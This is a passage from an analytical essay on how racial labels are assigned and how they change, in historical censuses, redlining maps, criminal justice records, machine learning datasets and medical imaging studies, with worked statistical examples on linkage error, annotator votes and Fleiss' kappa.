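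If a quarter of the links were false and two-thirds of those led to a white man (roughly the white share of the southern population), the apparent passing rate would be 16.7% even if nobody passed. Two-way searches should produce fewer false links than this, but how many fewer is uncertain. Sasaki and Zimran (2025), in *Using Discrepancies to Correct for False Matches in Historical Linked Data*, propose estimating the share of false links from traits that should match. In a simplified case where correctly linked records always agree, if the father's birthplace differs between the records of two unrelated men half the time and between linked records 10% of the time, about a fifth of the links are false.

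Much of the supporting evidence in Dahis and colleagues is consistent with both real passing and false matches between census records. Of the men who apparently passed, 88.4% had moved to another county or state, compared with 39.2% of the others. Among men who had a Black wife at the first census and a white wife at the second, 98.6% were themselves recorded as white at the second. Men who passed had to move and either leave their families or take them along, but an unrelated white man matched by mistake would also tend to live elsewhere and have a white wife. The apparent rate of passing was 24.3% for men with names more typical of white men, such as Walter and Clarence, and 7.4% for men with names such as Elijah and Booker. A white-sounding name might have made passing easier, but it also made a false match with a white man more likely.

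A better check uses the birthplaces of the men's parents. In Alabama, Georgia and Louisiana, the ordinary method gave a passing rate of 13.5%. The researchers then also required the parents' birth states to match, and included only men with at least one parent born in a different state from their own. Records of two different men would seldom match on that detail, yet the rate was 13.6%. This suggests that many of the changes in the record were genuine, although the test covers only about 1% of the Black men in those states.

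### How small errors imitate switching

Even a correct link between two census records doesn't show that a man chose to pass, because the enumerator may have made a mistake. Dahis and colleagues think such mistakes were rare. Between 1920 and 1940, 15% of linked Black men were recorded as white in the next census, but only 0.7% of linked white men were recorded as Black. The researchers argue that if enumerators had often confused the two groups, more white men would have changed labels.

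A hypothetical population shows the problem with this argument. Of 100,000 people, 90,000 are white and 10,000 are Black, and nobody ever changes. Each year a clerk records everyone's race and gets 1% of each group wrong at random. In the first year he labels 900 white people Black and 100 Black people white. The records for two years then look like this:

| First-year label | Labeled white in second year | Labeled Black in second year |
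|---|---|---|
| White (89,200 people) | 88,210 | 990 (1.1%) |
| Black (10,800 people) | 990 (9.2%) | 9,810 |

The same number of people seem to move from Black to white as from white to Black, but they make up a much larger share of the smaller group. An analyst who compared the percentages might conclude that Black people were eager to become white and that white people almost never did the reverse.

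In the real figures, there were about nine white men for every Black man, and the method linked 9.3% of Black men and 20% of white men. For every 100,000 Black men, it therefore found about 1,400 who became white, and among the corresponding 900,000 white men, about 1,260 who became Black. Errors in labeling or linking would produce this near balance. Passing could also produce it, but only if almost as many men returned to living as Black as left. Some probably did return, since 30% of the men who apparently passed were recorded as Black again at the following census, but an enumerator's mistake in the middle census would produce the same pattern.

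Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2025), in *Passing as White*, linked the death records of men who died between 1975 and 2005 to earlier censuses. They found that 8.5% of Black men passed as white, about half the other estimate. They also compared brothers in 2,246 families and found that those who passed lived about 9.4 months longer. They avoid calling this a causal effect. False matches could create part of the difference, because the "brother" who passed might be an unrelated white man, and Black men in the data lived about 23 months less than the average for all the men, who were mostly white.

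These studies are therefore better evidence that passing happened than of how common it was. In each genuine case, two enumerators recorded different races for the same man, so the label was not a neutral measurement. These cases also suggest that the label was not neutral in use, because few people would have left their families to change a label that made no difference.

### Answers that changed between 2000 and 2010

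Enumerators no longer supply most of the census answers about race and Hispanic origin, but a person's answers can still change from one census to the next. Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014), in *America's Churning Races*, linked individual responses to the 2000 and 2010 censuses inside the Census Bureau. According to the abstract, about 9.8 million people, or 6% of those linked, had a different race or Hispanic origin response in 2010. The linked group does not represent the whole population, so the national rate could be higher or lower.

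The changes were unevenly distributed. In preliminary figures reported by the Pew Research Center, about 2.5 million people went from Hispanic and "some other race" to Hispanic and white, while 1.3 million went the other way. Because people moved in both directions, much of the change doesn't show in the totals. The 2010 form had added a note that Hispanic origins are not races, which may have prompted some of the changes. In *Ethnoracial Transformations*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues linked the 2010 census to surveys from the following decade and found a similar mix of stable categories and large flows between others.

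American Indian answers were especially unstable. In a 2016 study described by Science News, Liebler and her collaborators looked at people who reported being American Indian in the 2000 census, the 2010 census or both. Fewer than a third gave the same answer both times. The others added it, dropped it or switched between American Indian alone and American Indian with another race. Liebler thinks changes like these help to explain why the recorded American Indian population grew from 524,000 in 1960 to almost 2 million in 1990, more than births could have added.

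The sociologist Wendy Roth interviewed 100 people who had bought genetic ancestry tests and spoke to 89 of them again after the 2010 census. About 14% had changed the race they reported because of their test results. The sample is small and consists of people curious enough to pay for a test, so it can't show how common such changes are.

A person may have several ancestries and good reasons to mention different ones at different times, so none of these people necessarily made a mistake. But the changes can affect policy. Liebler points out that people who newly report being American Indian have education levels closer to those of white Americans. When they join the category, average education rises even if nobody on a reservation has gained any schooling, and the government may conclude that American Indian students need less help.

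### The multiracial boom of 2020

The 2020 census counted 10.2% of the population as multiracial, up from an estimated 3.4% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a change in how the bureau processed the answers, although news reports described it as a multiracial boom.

The 2020 census form asked people who marked "White" or "Black" to also write in their origins. If the written origin was not classified under the marked race, an algorithm added a second race to the person's record. Someone who marked only "White" and wrote in a Latin American nationality, for example, could be recorded as White and "some other race". The Census Bureau's count of Hispanic people with more than one race rose from about 3 million in 2010 to 20 million in 2020.

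*Rise of Multiracials* uses the Current Population Survey, whose processing did not change in this period, to test whether Americans had also begun to see themselves differently. The survey shows no sharp shift in how people identified. It is much smaller than the census and collects answers differently, so it can't give the exact size of the error. But a real change large enough to triple the multiracial share in a year should have appeared there.

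In the 2020 census, respondents reported their own race, but a program then assigned race to some of them, as an enumerator would. A respondent who marked one box could be counted as having two races. The published figure did not show this, and anyone who compares the 2010 and 2020 data will find millions of people who seem to have changed race.

### Whether jail or poverty changes a person's race

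The sociologists Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein concluded in 2008 that social status helps to determine race, as well as the other way around. They used a national survey that had followed about 12,700 young people since 1979. At the end of most interviews until 1998, the interviewer recorded the respondent's race as white, Black or "other" without asking. About a fifth of the respondents received more than one label over the years. Among people who had the same label at the previous interview, those who had since been in jail, unemployed or poor were more likely to be recorded as Black and less likely to be recorded as white.

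In a 2016 reply in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Kramer, DeFina and Hannon argued that ordinary measurement error could explain the pattern. The imaginary population above shows how. Suppose 1% of its white people and 5% of its Black people go to jail, and the clerk's mistakes have nothing to do with jail. Among people labeled white in the first year, about 14 of the 896 who were jailed would be labeled Black in the second, or 1.5%, compared with 976 of the 88,304 who were not jailed, or 1.1%. Jail would appear to make people 40% more likely to be relabeled Black because a few of the people labeled white were Black all along, and they were more likely both to go to jail and to be labeled Black the next time.

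In *Is Race Really So Fluid?*, Alba, Lindeman and Insolera questioned how widespread the changes were. They argued that the changes were concentrated among people who fit the three categories poorly, including many Hispanic respondents, and that interviewers labeled most other people consistently.

Saperstein and Penner answered that their critics had assumed each person has one true race, so that every other label must be a mistake. They noted that respondents' own descriptions of their race had also shifted with status, which interviewers' mistakes can't explain. This is a fair reply, although the survey worded its question about race differently in 1979 and 2002, which could have caused some of the shifts. Their argument that the changes followed status instead of occurring at random is weaker, because random mistakes can also produce changes that follow status.

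One way to distinguish the two explanations is by how long a changed label lasts. A mistake should usually disappear at the next interview, while an effect of status should last about as long as the status does. Experiments avoid this problem. In 2011 Penner, Saperstein and three colleagues showed people computer-generated faces in high-status or low-status clothes. People were more likely to see the same face as Black when it appeared with low-status clothes, and the effect was strongest for racially ambiguous faces. The experiment shows that status cues can affect racial judgments, but it doesn't measure how often they changed labels in the survey.

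Historical records support the same conclusion. Saperstein and Gullickson (2013), in *A "Mulatto Escape Hatch" in the United States*, linked Southern men across censuses from 1870 to 1920 and found that they often moved between "black" and "mulatto" and that a man's label tended to vary with his occupation. Dahis and colleagues also linked census records and found that only 25.9% of men recorded as mulatto in 1910 had the same label in 1920, while 54.2% were recorded as black and 19.5% as white. False matches exaggerate how often labels changed, but they are unlikely to explain why occupation predicted the label.

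*The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* (Adukia, Hornbeck and colleagues, 2025) compares census race labels with a separate record of skin color. The Freedman's Savings Bank, founded in 1865 for formerly enslaved people, noted its depositors' complexions. Among depositors with the same light brown skin, those who were wealthier or literate were more likely to be listed as white or mulatto in the 1870 census. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, status had a similar influence across ages, sexes and regions. Depositors were not typical of all Black Americans, and a bank clerk's description of skin color is also a judgment. But clerks recorded complexion separately from the census, so the comparison is better evidence than two census labels alone.

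If wealth makes people more likely to be recorded as white, a comparison of white and Black wealth will exaggerate the gap, because the census will have counted some of the richest people of mixed ancestry as white. Adjusting for race in a statistical model can then introduce a new bias. Fairness tests in machine learning are also affected, because they treat the label A as fixed before the outcome Y. If Y partly determines A, the groups differ in Y for a reason unrelated to the decision under test.

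Present-day police and prison records raise a similar concern. Mueller-Smith et al. (2024) compared the race recorded in criminal justice files with the race in Census Bureau records, which mostly comes from the person or a relative. They describe practical constraints that make it harder to correct an official's mistaken entry. An official who assigns a label at an arrest already knows that the person is under arrest, so that knowledge could influence the label in the way Penner and Saperstein describe.

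### Siblings with different labels

Ideally, a researcher would measure the effects of a label by comparing people who differ only in that label. In *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues (2026) came close by finding 35,992 families in which enumerators had recorded one sibling as "Black" and another of the same sex as "Mulatto". They started from 99 million children in the censuses of 1870 to 1920 and linked them to their adult records.

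The enumerators seem to have classified people by appearance. When one parent was mulatto and the other black, a strict ancestry rule would have made every child mulatto, but enumerators recorded between 34% and 53% of these children as black.

In the general population, mulatto sons grew up to earn 13.6% more than black sons, but between brothers the difference almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that most of the gap between lighter and darker men came from differences between families, such as where they lived and whether the parents could read, which reflected earlier discrimination. Girls recorded as black, however, were about 2 percentage points less likely to attend school than their sisters recorded as mulatto and 4.3 points less likely to be married as adults, and their husbands probably earned about 2% less.

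No employer or suitor saw the census form, so the entry can't have caused these outcomes. The study uses it as a rough record of how a child looked to strangers and measures the effect of that appearance. The results also depend on how records were linked. Some alternative methods favor matches in which the recorded race agrees, and these sometimes show no difference between sisters. The researchers argue that such methods remove the people whose labels changed.

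The distinction between white and nonwhite mattered far more than distinctions within the Black population. In 1940, men whom enumerators had recorded as white in childhood earned 68.6% more than those recorded as mulatto.

### The redlining maps

Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression, graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities for lending risk. Local real estate experts helped assign the grades, which ran from A, shown in green on the agency's maps, to D, shown in red. Their forms had spaces for the share of Black residents and for the "infiltration" of groups they considered undesirable, and the recorded race of residents helped determine a neighborhood's grade. Lenders and officials could see the grades and act on them. The term "redlining", for refusing credit to whole neighborhoods, is often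 traced to these maps.

Neighborhoods that received a D are still poorer on average, but they were already poor when the HOLC graded them. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder tried to separate the effect of the grade from the conditions behind it. They used census records from 1910 to 2010 to compare blocks within about a quarter mile of each other on opposite sides of a boundary between grades. The two sides were often diverging before the maps existed, so the economists also compared these boundaries with places that had similar earlier trends but where the HOLC had drawn no line.

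After the maps, the D side of a boundary became more heavily Black than the C side and had lower homeownership rates and house values. The racial gap grew until about the 1970s and then shrank. The economists estimated that the maps could explain roughly 15% to 30% of the gap in homeownership and in the Black share of residents between C and D neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980. The HOLC generally mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so as a second test they compared cities just above and just below that cutoff and found broadly similar effects.

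Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh used census data on households in large northern cities to study how the HOLC drew the maps. Most Black homeowners lived in areas graded D, but about nine in ten homeowners in those areas were white. The economists estimated that racial bias in drawing the boundaries could explain at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Earlier discrimination had already confined most of them to neighborhoods with old buildings and low prices, which would have received a low grade anyway.

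Fishback, Rose, Snowden and Storrs also questioned whether the maps determined who got loans. The HOLC made nearly all of its loans before it finished the maps, including many to Black homeowners and in areas it later graded D. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages from 1934, largely avoided Black borrowers and older city neighborhoods from the start, before the HOLC maps existed. The detailed evidence comes from only three cities, Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, but it suggests the FHA did not need the maps to discriminate.

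The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because a map can mostly record existing conditions and still make them worse, and Aaronson and his co-authors attribute only a minority of the later gap to the maps. The dispute is about whether the places they compared were similar enough. Census data omit some things an assessor could see, such as a leaking roof or a nearby factory, and a decline that these caused would look like an effect of the grade. The FHA's decisions may also have followed some of the same boundaries, in which case the estimates would attribute harm done by the FHA to the HOLC's maps.

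Fishback and his co-authors mainly address whether the grades were neutral as measurements. If they are right, an assessor who ignored race would have given most of these neighborhoods the same grade. Aaronson and his co-authors test whether the grades were neutral in use, and an accurate grade can fail that test. A lender who refused a mortgage because a D grade correctly reflected low prices would have pushed prices lower, harming the Black families whom earlier discrimination had confined to the neighborhood.

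## Where the labels in machine learning datasets come from

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tested it on people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored before trial. The data became one of the most popular test cases in research on algorithmic fairness. Its race labels came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which had recorded each person as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other".

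ProPublica found that the score's errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such scores went on to a new arrest. The two standards conflicted because the groups had different overall rearrest rates.

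Both sides of the COMPAS dispute calculated their figures from the sheriff's race labels, and few people asked how deputies had chosen them. COMPAS did not take race as an input, so critics looked for other inputs that stood in for it. ProPublica's reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that they had matched 3.75% to the wrong criminal record, but they used the race classifications as they were. Benthall and Haynes objected in 2019 that researchers had scrutinized the algorithm and largely ignored the sheriff's statistics. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to establish whether the defendants had chosen their own race labels and concluded that this was unclear.

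### How police labels travel

Research on other agencies suggests what probably happened. For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) interviewed seven people who knew how agencies keep records and read five procedural guides. They concluded that the critical record is the police incident report, in which the arresting officer usually writes down the race he or she perceives. Courts typically copy the race from this report. Because information tends to pass in one direction and staff see corrections as legally or bureaucratically burdensome, the officer's first impression can remain in a person's records throughout the system. Prisons are more likely to ask people their race, partly because some use it to assign housing.

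The three economists compared these labels with Census Bureau records and found mismatches for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Most involved people whom the Census Bureau lists as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or American Indian. Police and courts usually recorded Black and white people the same way the Census Bureau did.

If Broward County's records are similar, ProPublica's main result still holds. Its data included 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, and 349 of them had received a medium or high score. Suppose a tenth of the 1,488 were Hispanic people whom deputies had entered as white. If none of them had received a medium or high score, the corrected rate for white defendants would be 26%, and if all of them had, it would be 15%. Both are far below the 45% for Black defendants. Results for the smaller groups are much less reliable. ProPublica's main sample of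 6,172 people included only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, so a few wrong entries could substantially change the rates for these groups.

Police also supplied labels for research on faces. MORPH-II, a benchmark for face recognition, contains 55,134 mugshots of 13,617 people, according to *Gender Effect on Face Recognition for a Large Longitudinal Database* (2018). Police photographed many of these people several times over five years, so researchers can compare entries for the same person. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) lists 33 people with more than one recorded race, one with more than one gender, and 1,779 with more than one birth date.

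Race is therefore much more consistent than date of birth in these records, but it may not be more reliable, because an officer who copied the race from an earlier booking would produce the same consistency as one who asked each time. *Preliminary Studies* describes most mugshot data as self-reported, whereas Finlay and colleagues found that officers usually decide the label, and MORPH-II doesn't include the information needed to tell which is true of its entries. The researchers who cleaned the data settled each of the 33 conflicts by choosing the most frequent label, looking at the photographs until the team agreed, or entering "Other". The final labels in those cases partly reflect the researchers' judgment of what officers had recorded.

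### Missing explanations

Many other datasets lack an explanation of their labels. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) collected 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019 and found 92 datasets of images of people mentioned in them. Three of the researchers read the documentation for each dataset and recorded whether it included race or gender, whether its makers gave a source for their categories, and whether they described how the categories were assigned.

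Thirty-three of the datasets had labels on individual images. All 33 labeled gender, almost always as male or female, and 15 labeled race. Only six of those 15 came with a description of how annotators had assigned race, and three of the six also came with a source for the categories. For gender, four of the 33 came with a description of the process and two with a source for the categories.

The categories varied widely. One dataset divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Microsoft built another from photographs of celebrities, and its documentation listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as the major races of the world. A third had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women.

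Scheuerman and colleagues studied documents, so they can't tell how many teams annotated carefully but left out the details. Someone who downloads a dataset usually has only the documents to judge by, too.

Researchers who use such datasets seldom explain their choice of categories either. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discuss race from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Abdu coded each paper line by line for how it defined race and what reasons it gave. The 24 papers that used specific racial categories used 14 different sets of them. Eleven compared only Black and white people. Only nine gave a reason for their choice, and none used the exact categories of the census.

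Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other", and one left them out. Researchers who justified their categories often cited convenience. One team kept race and Hispanic origin in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had stored them that way. Another had no demographic data, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the table as a substitute.

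Abdu and colleagues don't claim their results hold beyond these papers. A single coder's interpretations are hard to check, but the counts of categories leave less room for interpretation. The counts are consistent with the complaint in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that researchers frequently adopt racial categories with little attention to their history or suitability. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) still described the racial categories in fairness research as generally limited to Black and white.

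### From guideline to vote

When no official record exists, the makers of a dataset usually pay people to label it. Suppose a team has collected photographs of faces from the web. The team first writes a guideline, in which it might tell annotators to choose either the race that a person appears to be or the race that the person would probably choose. These instructions can produce different labels for the same photograph.

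The team also decides which options to offer. The 10k US Adult Faces dataset offers seven: White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern and other. An annotator labeling someone with a Black mother and a Korean father has to choose Black, East Asian or other.

The team then decides how many people will label each photograph. The 10k US Adult Faces team used twelve workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but many teams use three. The team reduces the answers to one label, typically by majority vote. PubFig, a dataset of public figures, includes only labels on which all three workers agreed. Requiring full agreement makes the data more consistent, but it tends to remove faces that people find hard to classify, so the remaining faces are more typical of their category than faces in the population are.

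A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. Suppose six in ten potential annotators would label a certain woman Black and the other four would label her white. The probability that most of three randomly chosen annotators label her Black is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

A second team that followed the same procedure would have about a one-in-three chance of labeling the woman white. With eleven annotators, the chance of labeling her Black rises to about 75%, and with a very large panel it approaches 100%. Extra annotators make the label easier to reproduce, but four in ten people would still disagree with it, and nobody has asked the woman how she identifies.

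### Measuring agreement

Fleiss' kappa is a common statistic for measuring how far a group of annotators agree. It compares their actual agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this invented example, three annotators label ten photographs with two options.

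| Number of photographs | Votes on each | Label after the vote | Share of annotator pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 White | White | 1 |
| 3 | 3 Black | Black | 1 |
| 2 | 2 White, 1 Black | White | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 White, 2 Black | Black | 1/3 |

Observed agreement is the average of the last column over the ten photographs, which is 0.80. The annotators cast 17 of their 30 votes for "White" and 13 for "Black". If they had voted at random in those proportions, two of them would have agreed with probability (17/30)² + (13/30)², or about 0.51. Kappa is therefore:

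(0.80 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.59

The finished dataset would list six white people and four Black people, with no sign that the annotators disagreed about three of the ten.

Kappa depends on both the mix of photographs and the annotators. Suppose seven photographs each had three votes for "White" and the other three each had two for "White" and one for "Black". The annotators would agree as often as before, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82 because nearly every vote was for "White", and kappa would fall to about −0.11. Researchers can therefore compare kappas more safely within one set of images than between sets with different mixes.

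Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, used kappa to compare whole datasets and found that datasets with the same category names had sorted people differently. They chose four face datasets with roughly the same categories (Black, white, East Asian and South Asian). They trained a classifier on each, on the theory that it would learn how that dataset's annotators labeled faces, and then had all four classify the same faces. Kappa averaged 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian faces, about 0.65 for South Asian faces and about 0.62 for white faces.

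Khan and Fu also collected small sets of photographs from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and strongly about Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets encode stereotypes, and that the high agreement on Black faces came partly from a narrow idea of who is Black. If they are right, high agreement can be a sign of a problem with a label.

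The ethnic groups had between 27 and 49 photographs each, which is too few for precise estimates. A classifier is also an imperfect substitute for an annotator, and may disagree with other classifiers because its training data had no similar face. Khan and Fu tested this by dividing each dataset into three parts and training a separate classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed 3% to 9% more, on average, than classifiers trained on different datasets, although each had a third as much training data. This suggests that the datasets' labeling rules differ, but that much of the disagreement would exist even within one dataset.

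### Labels for language models

Benchmarks for language models, which test them on fixed sets of questions or sentences, often use a demographic label as a word in a sentence. Wang describes a prominent test suite built from 16 stereotypes in the research literature, such as the claim that women should not work in science and engineering. Its makers combined every stereotype with every group on their list of stereotyped groups. This produced the claim that Asians should not work in science and engineering, which contradicts the usual stereotype. A model can reject that claim without showing anything about how it handles real prejudice against Asians.

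Wang attributes such mistakes to a preference in machine learning for methods that apply everywhere. Fairness researchers often define the variable A as "race or gender" and use the same method for both, but the labels can go wrong in different ways. A person's age changes predictably, gender may change unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but depends on context, so an analyst who merges old records will find different errors in each column.

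Some researchers also use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, perhaps a 45-year-old Black woman from Ohio, and record the model's answer as hers. The demographic label on that answer is neither self-identification nor ascription in the usual sense, because no such woman answered. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared the answers of four language models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers often resembled what outsiders thought members of a group would say more than what the members said, and they varied less than the answers of real people. One likely reason for the resemblance is that online text seldom identifies its writer's race or gender, so a model learns from what people write about a group as well as what its members write. Newer models have replaced the ones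 in the study and may perform differently.

### Skin tone instead of race

Some makers of image datasets record skin tone instead of race. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did so in 2018 for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of members of parliament. They considered racial labels unstable, and they noted that default camera settings suit lighter skin. Three annotators, including the researchers, placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist decided the final value. The researchers then grouped the faces as "lighter" or "darker".

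The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created his skin type scale in 1975 to estimate how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet treatment. It originally had four types, all for white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. Doctors assigned a type by asking patients how easily they burned and tanned. An annotator who assigns a type from a photograph is judging color, so the same numbers measure something different.

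In 2022 Google released a ten-shade scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk that covers darker skin in more detail. The next year, Google researchers reported that annotators could use it to match an expert's judgments, even in difficult lighting. But annotators in different parts of the world gave systematically different answers. The researchers recommended using annotators from several regions and collecting more answers for each image.

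Whether skin tone is a good alternative to racial labels depends on what the researcher is testing. In a test of a camera or a face detector, skin tone may be what causes the errors. It is a poor substitute for race in a study of lending or arrests, because people with the same complexion can have different racial labels, as the Freedman's Bank depositors did. Abdu and colleagues found a paper that used skin color as a "surrogate for race membership" and cited Buolamwini and Gebru as a precedent, although those two had chosen skin tone to avoid racial labels.

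### The case for standard categories

Despite all these problems, standard racial categories are useful because they make results comparable. The prison systems that Finlay and colleagues studied did not share a standard set. Six of 23 states had no Hispanic category, and five had none for American Indians. A state without a Hispanic category reports no Hispanic prisoners, so federal statisticians use small surveys to estimate the missing figures. Finlay and colleagues calculated that the federal series may have understated the number of white prisoners in 2018 by 20% and Black prisoners by 17%.

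Broad categories also provide larger samples. An error rate of 50% measured on the 31 Asian defendants in ProPublica's sample has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If an analyst adds the 11 Native American defendants and the 343 people recorded as "Other", the margin falls to about 5 points. The result is more precise, but it describes a group that the analyst created by combining categories.

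Researchers also have legal reasons to use established categories. In 27 of the 60 papers that Abdu and colleagues read, the researchers described race as a legally protected category. American anti-discrimination law is organized around race, sex and other named attributes, and courts generally review government use of race more strictly than its use of sex. An auditor who invents new groups may learn more about a system but find it harder to show that the system breaks the law.

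Standard categories can hide some groups of people. Mickel points out that people of Middle Eastern and North African descent have usually counted as white in American data, so an auditor can't tell whether a system treats them worse than other white people. A combined Hispanic category similarly hides differences between Black and white Hispanics. The federal government added a Middle Eastern or North African category to Directive 15 in 2024, but that doesn't change older datasets. The same label can also mean different things in different countries. For example, "Black" in an Australian dataset may refer to Aboriginal people.

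A team can reduce this problem by collecting detailed answers and merging them into standard categories only when it reports results. Someone who receives only the merged data can't recover the detail.

Choosing who assigns the label involves a similar trade-off. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) judge self-identification likely to be the most accurate method, but many people decline to answer. Annotators can label every record, but this costs more and produces more mistakes, and they can't judge sexual orientation from a face. Statistical inference from other data is cheap and common, but Andrus and Villeneuve consider it the least accurate method when used alone. Accuracy here means agreement with the person's own answer, which isn't always the right standard when testing for discrimination. If landlords turn people away because of how they look,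 a stranger's judgment of an applicant's race may be more relevant than the applicant's own.

### A note for every label

Benthall and Haynes propose notes on who assigned each racial label, when and how, which would let analysts tell these kinds of label apart. In the COMPAS data, for example, one note might record that an arresting officer entered "Hispanic" in March 2013 based on a suspect's surname and appearance. Another might record that a defendant chose "Hispanic" from six options at the jail. An analyst could then calculate error rates separately for labels that officers assigned and labels that defendants chose, and see whether the results changed.

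Benthall and Haynes also want the notes to help analysts understand the political setting in which someone recorded the data, such as whether a one-drop rule was in effect. Such notes would make Virginia's altered birth certificates much easier to interpret, because the database would list the original entry and Walter Plecker's change as separate events with different authors.

The best-known documentation frameworks cover only part of this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, asks a dataset's makers how they identified subgroups and whether the people in the data reported the information themselves. Mickel's framework, CIRCSheets, goes further on race by asking who determines each person's category, whether people could choose more than one, and how the information might be wrong. But the makers answer once for the whole dataset. That is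 enough if every label came from the same source, but it could not show which rows in the Adult table were self-reported and which an interviewer filled in by observation.

American mortgage data come closer to the proposal. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report the race, ethnicity and sex of loan applicants to the government. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must record these by visual observation or surname. Since 2018, lenders have had to report for each applicant whether they did so. This rule predates Benthall and Haynes's paper and doesn't record who made the judgment, but it shows that lenders can note ascription in millions of records.

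Detailed notes could also create privacy risks. An entry with a date, a place and a description of the encounter is easier to trace to a person than the word "Hispanic" alone. Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that demographic data can become a basis for discrimination. A dataset's makers could restrict access to the notes and publish only whether each label was self-reported.

The proposal would take little extra work for datasets that rely on paid annotators. The team already has each worker's answer before it takes the vote, and usually knows when the worker gave it. It could publish all the answers, without the workers' identities, alongside the winning label.

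## Experiments with classifiers and with swapped labels

Researchers can train a classifier to predict a dataset's labels, and some classifiers succeed where people fail. If a classifier can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, the label may seem to be a fact of nature, whatever the category's history.

### Race in medical images

The strongest evidence for that view comes from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms from several hospital systems. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can see race in such images.

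The researchers measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and they did almost as well on images from hospitals they had not trained on. They scored 0.91 on hand X-rays, 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

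Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether factors such as body size and disease explained the network's accuracy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels reached 0.61 at best, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. The network still scored 0.94 on patients with no recorded disease, and 0.96 after the researchers removed the bone-density information. It worked on images so heavily filtered that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and usually on any one-ninth of an image. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, so disease may explain some of the accuracy, although balancing a dataset often means training on fewer images, which can also lower the score.

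A defender of natural categories can draw considerable support from this result, since a label with an ugly origin could still be related to something in the body. The signal holds up across hospitals and body parts, and no measured trait accounts for it. Groups with different ancestry do differ physically on average, and Gichoya and colleagues cite research on one such difference, in bone density.

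That could all be true without making the boundaries natural, because the researchers supplied them. They kept three groups, Asian, Black and White, and left out Native American patients because there were too few and Hispanic patients because the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently. In one of the main datasets, 28% of patients had no usable race label. If someone relabeled the same images with the categories of the 1890 census, a network trained on them might detect some difference between "quadroon" and "octoroon" patients. The researchers define race as "a social, political, and legal construct".

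High accuracy is also possible for labels that people plainly created. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to predict many facts about patients. The score was 0.97 for whether a patient had a pacemaker, which appears in the X-ray because a surgeon implanted it. The score was 0.70 for whether a patient had Medicaid, the public insurance program that Congress created in 1965, and 0.65 for whether the patient was married. The score for race was 0.66, but only 9% of the 1,296 patients in that dataset were Black, so the estimate is very imprecise.

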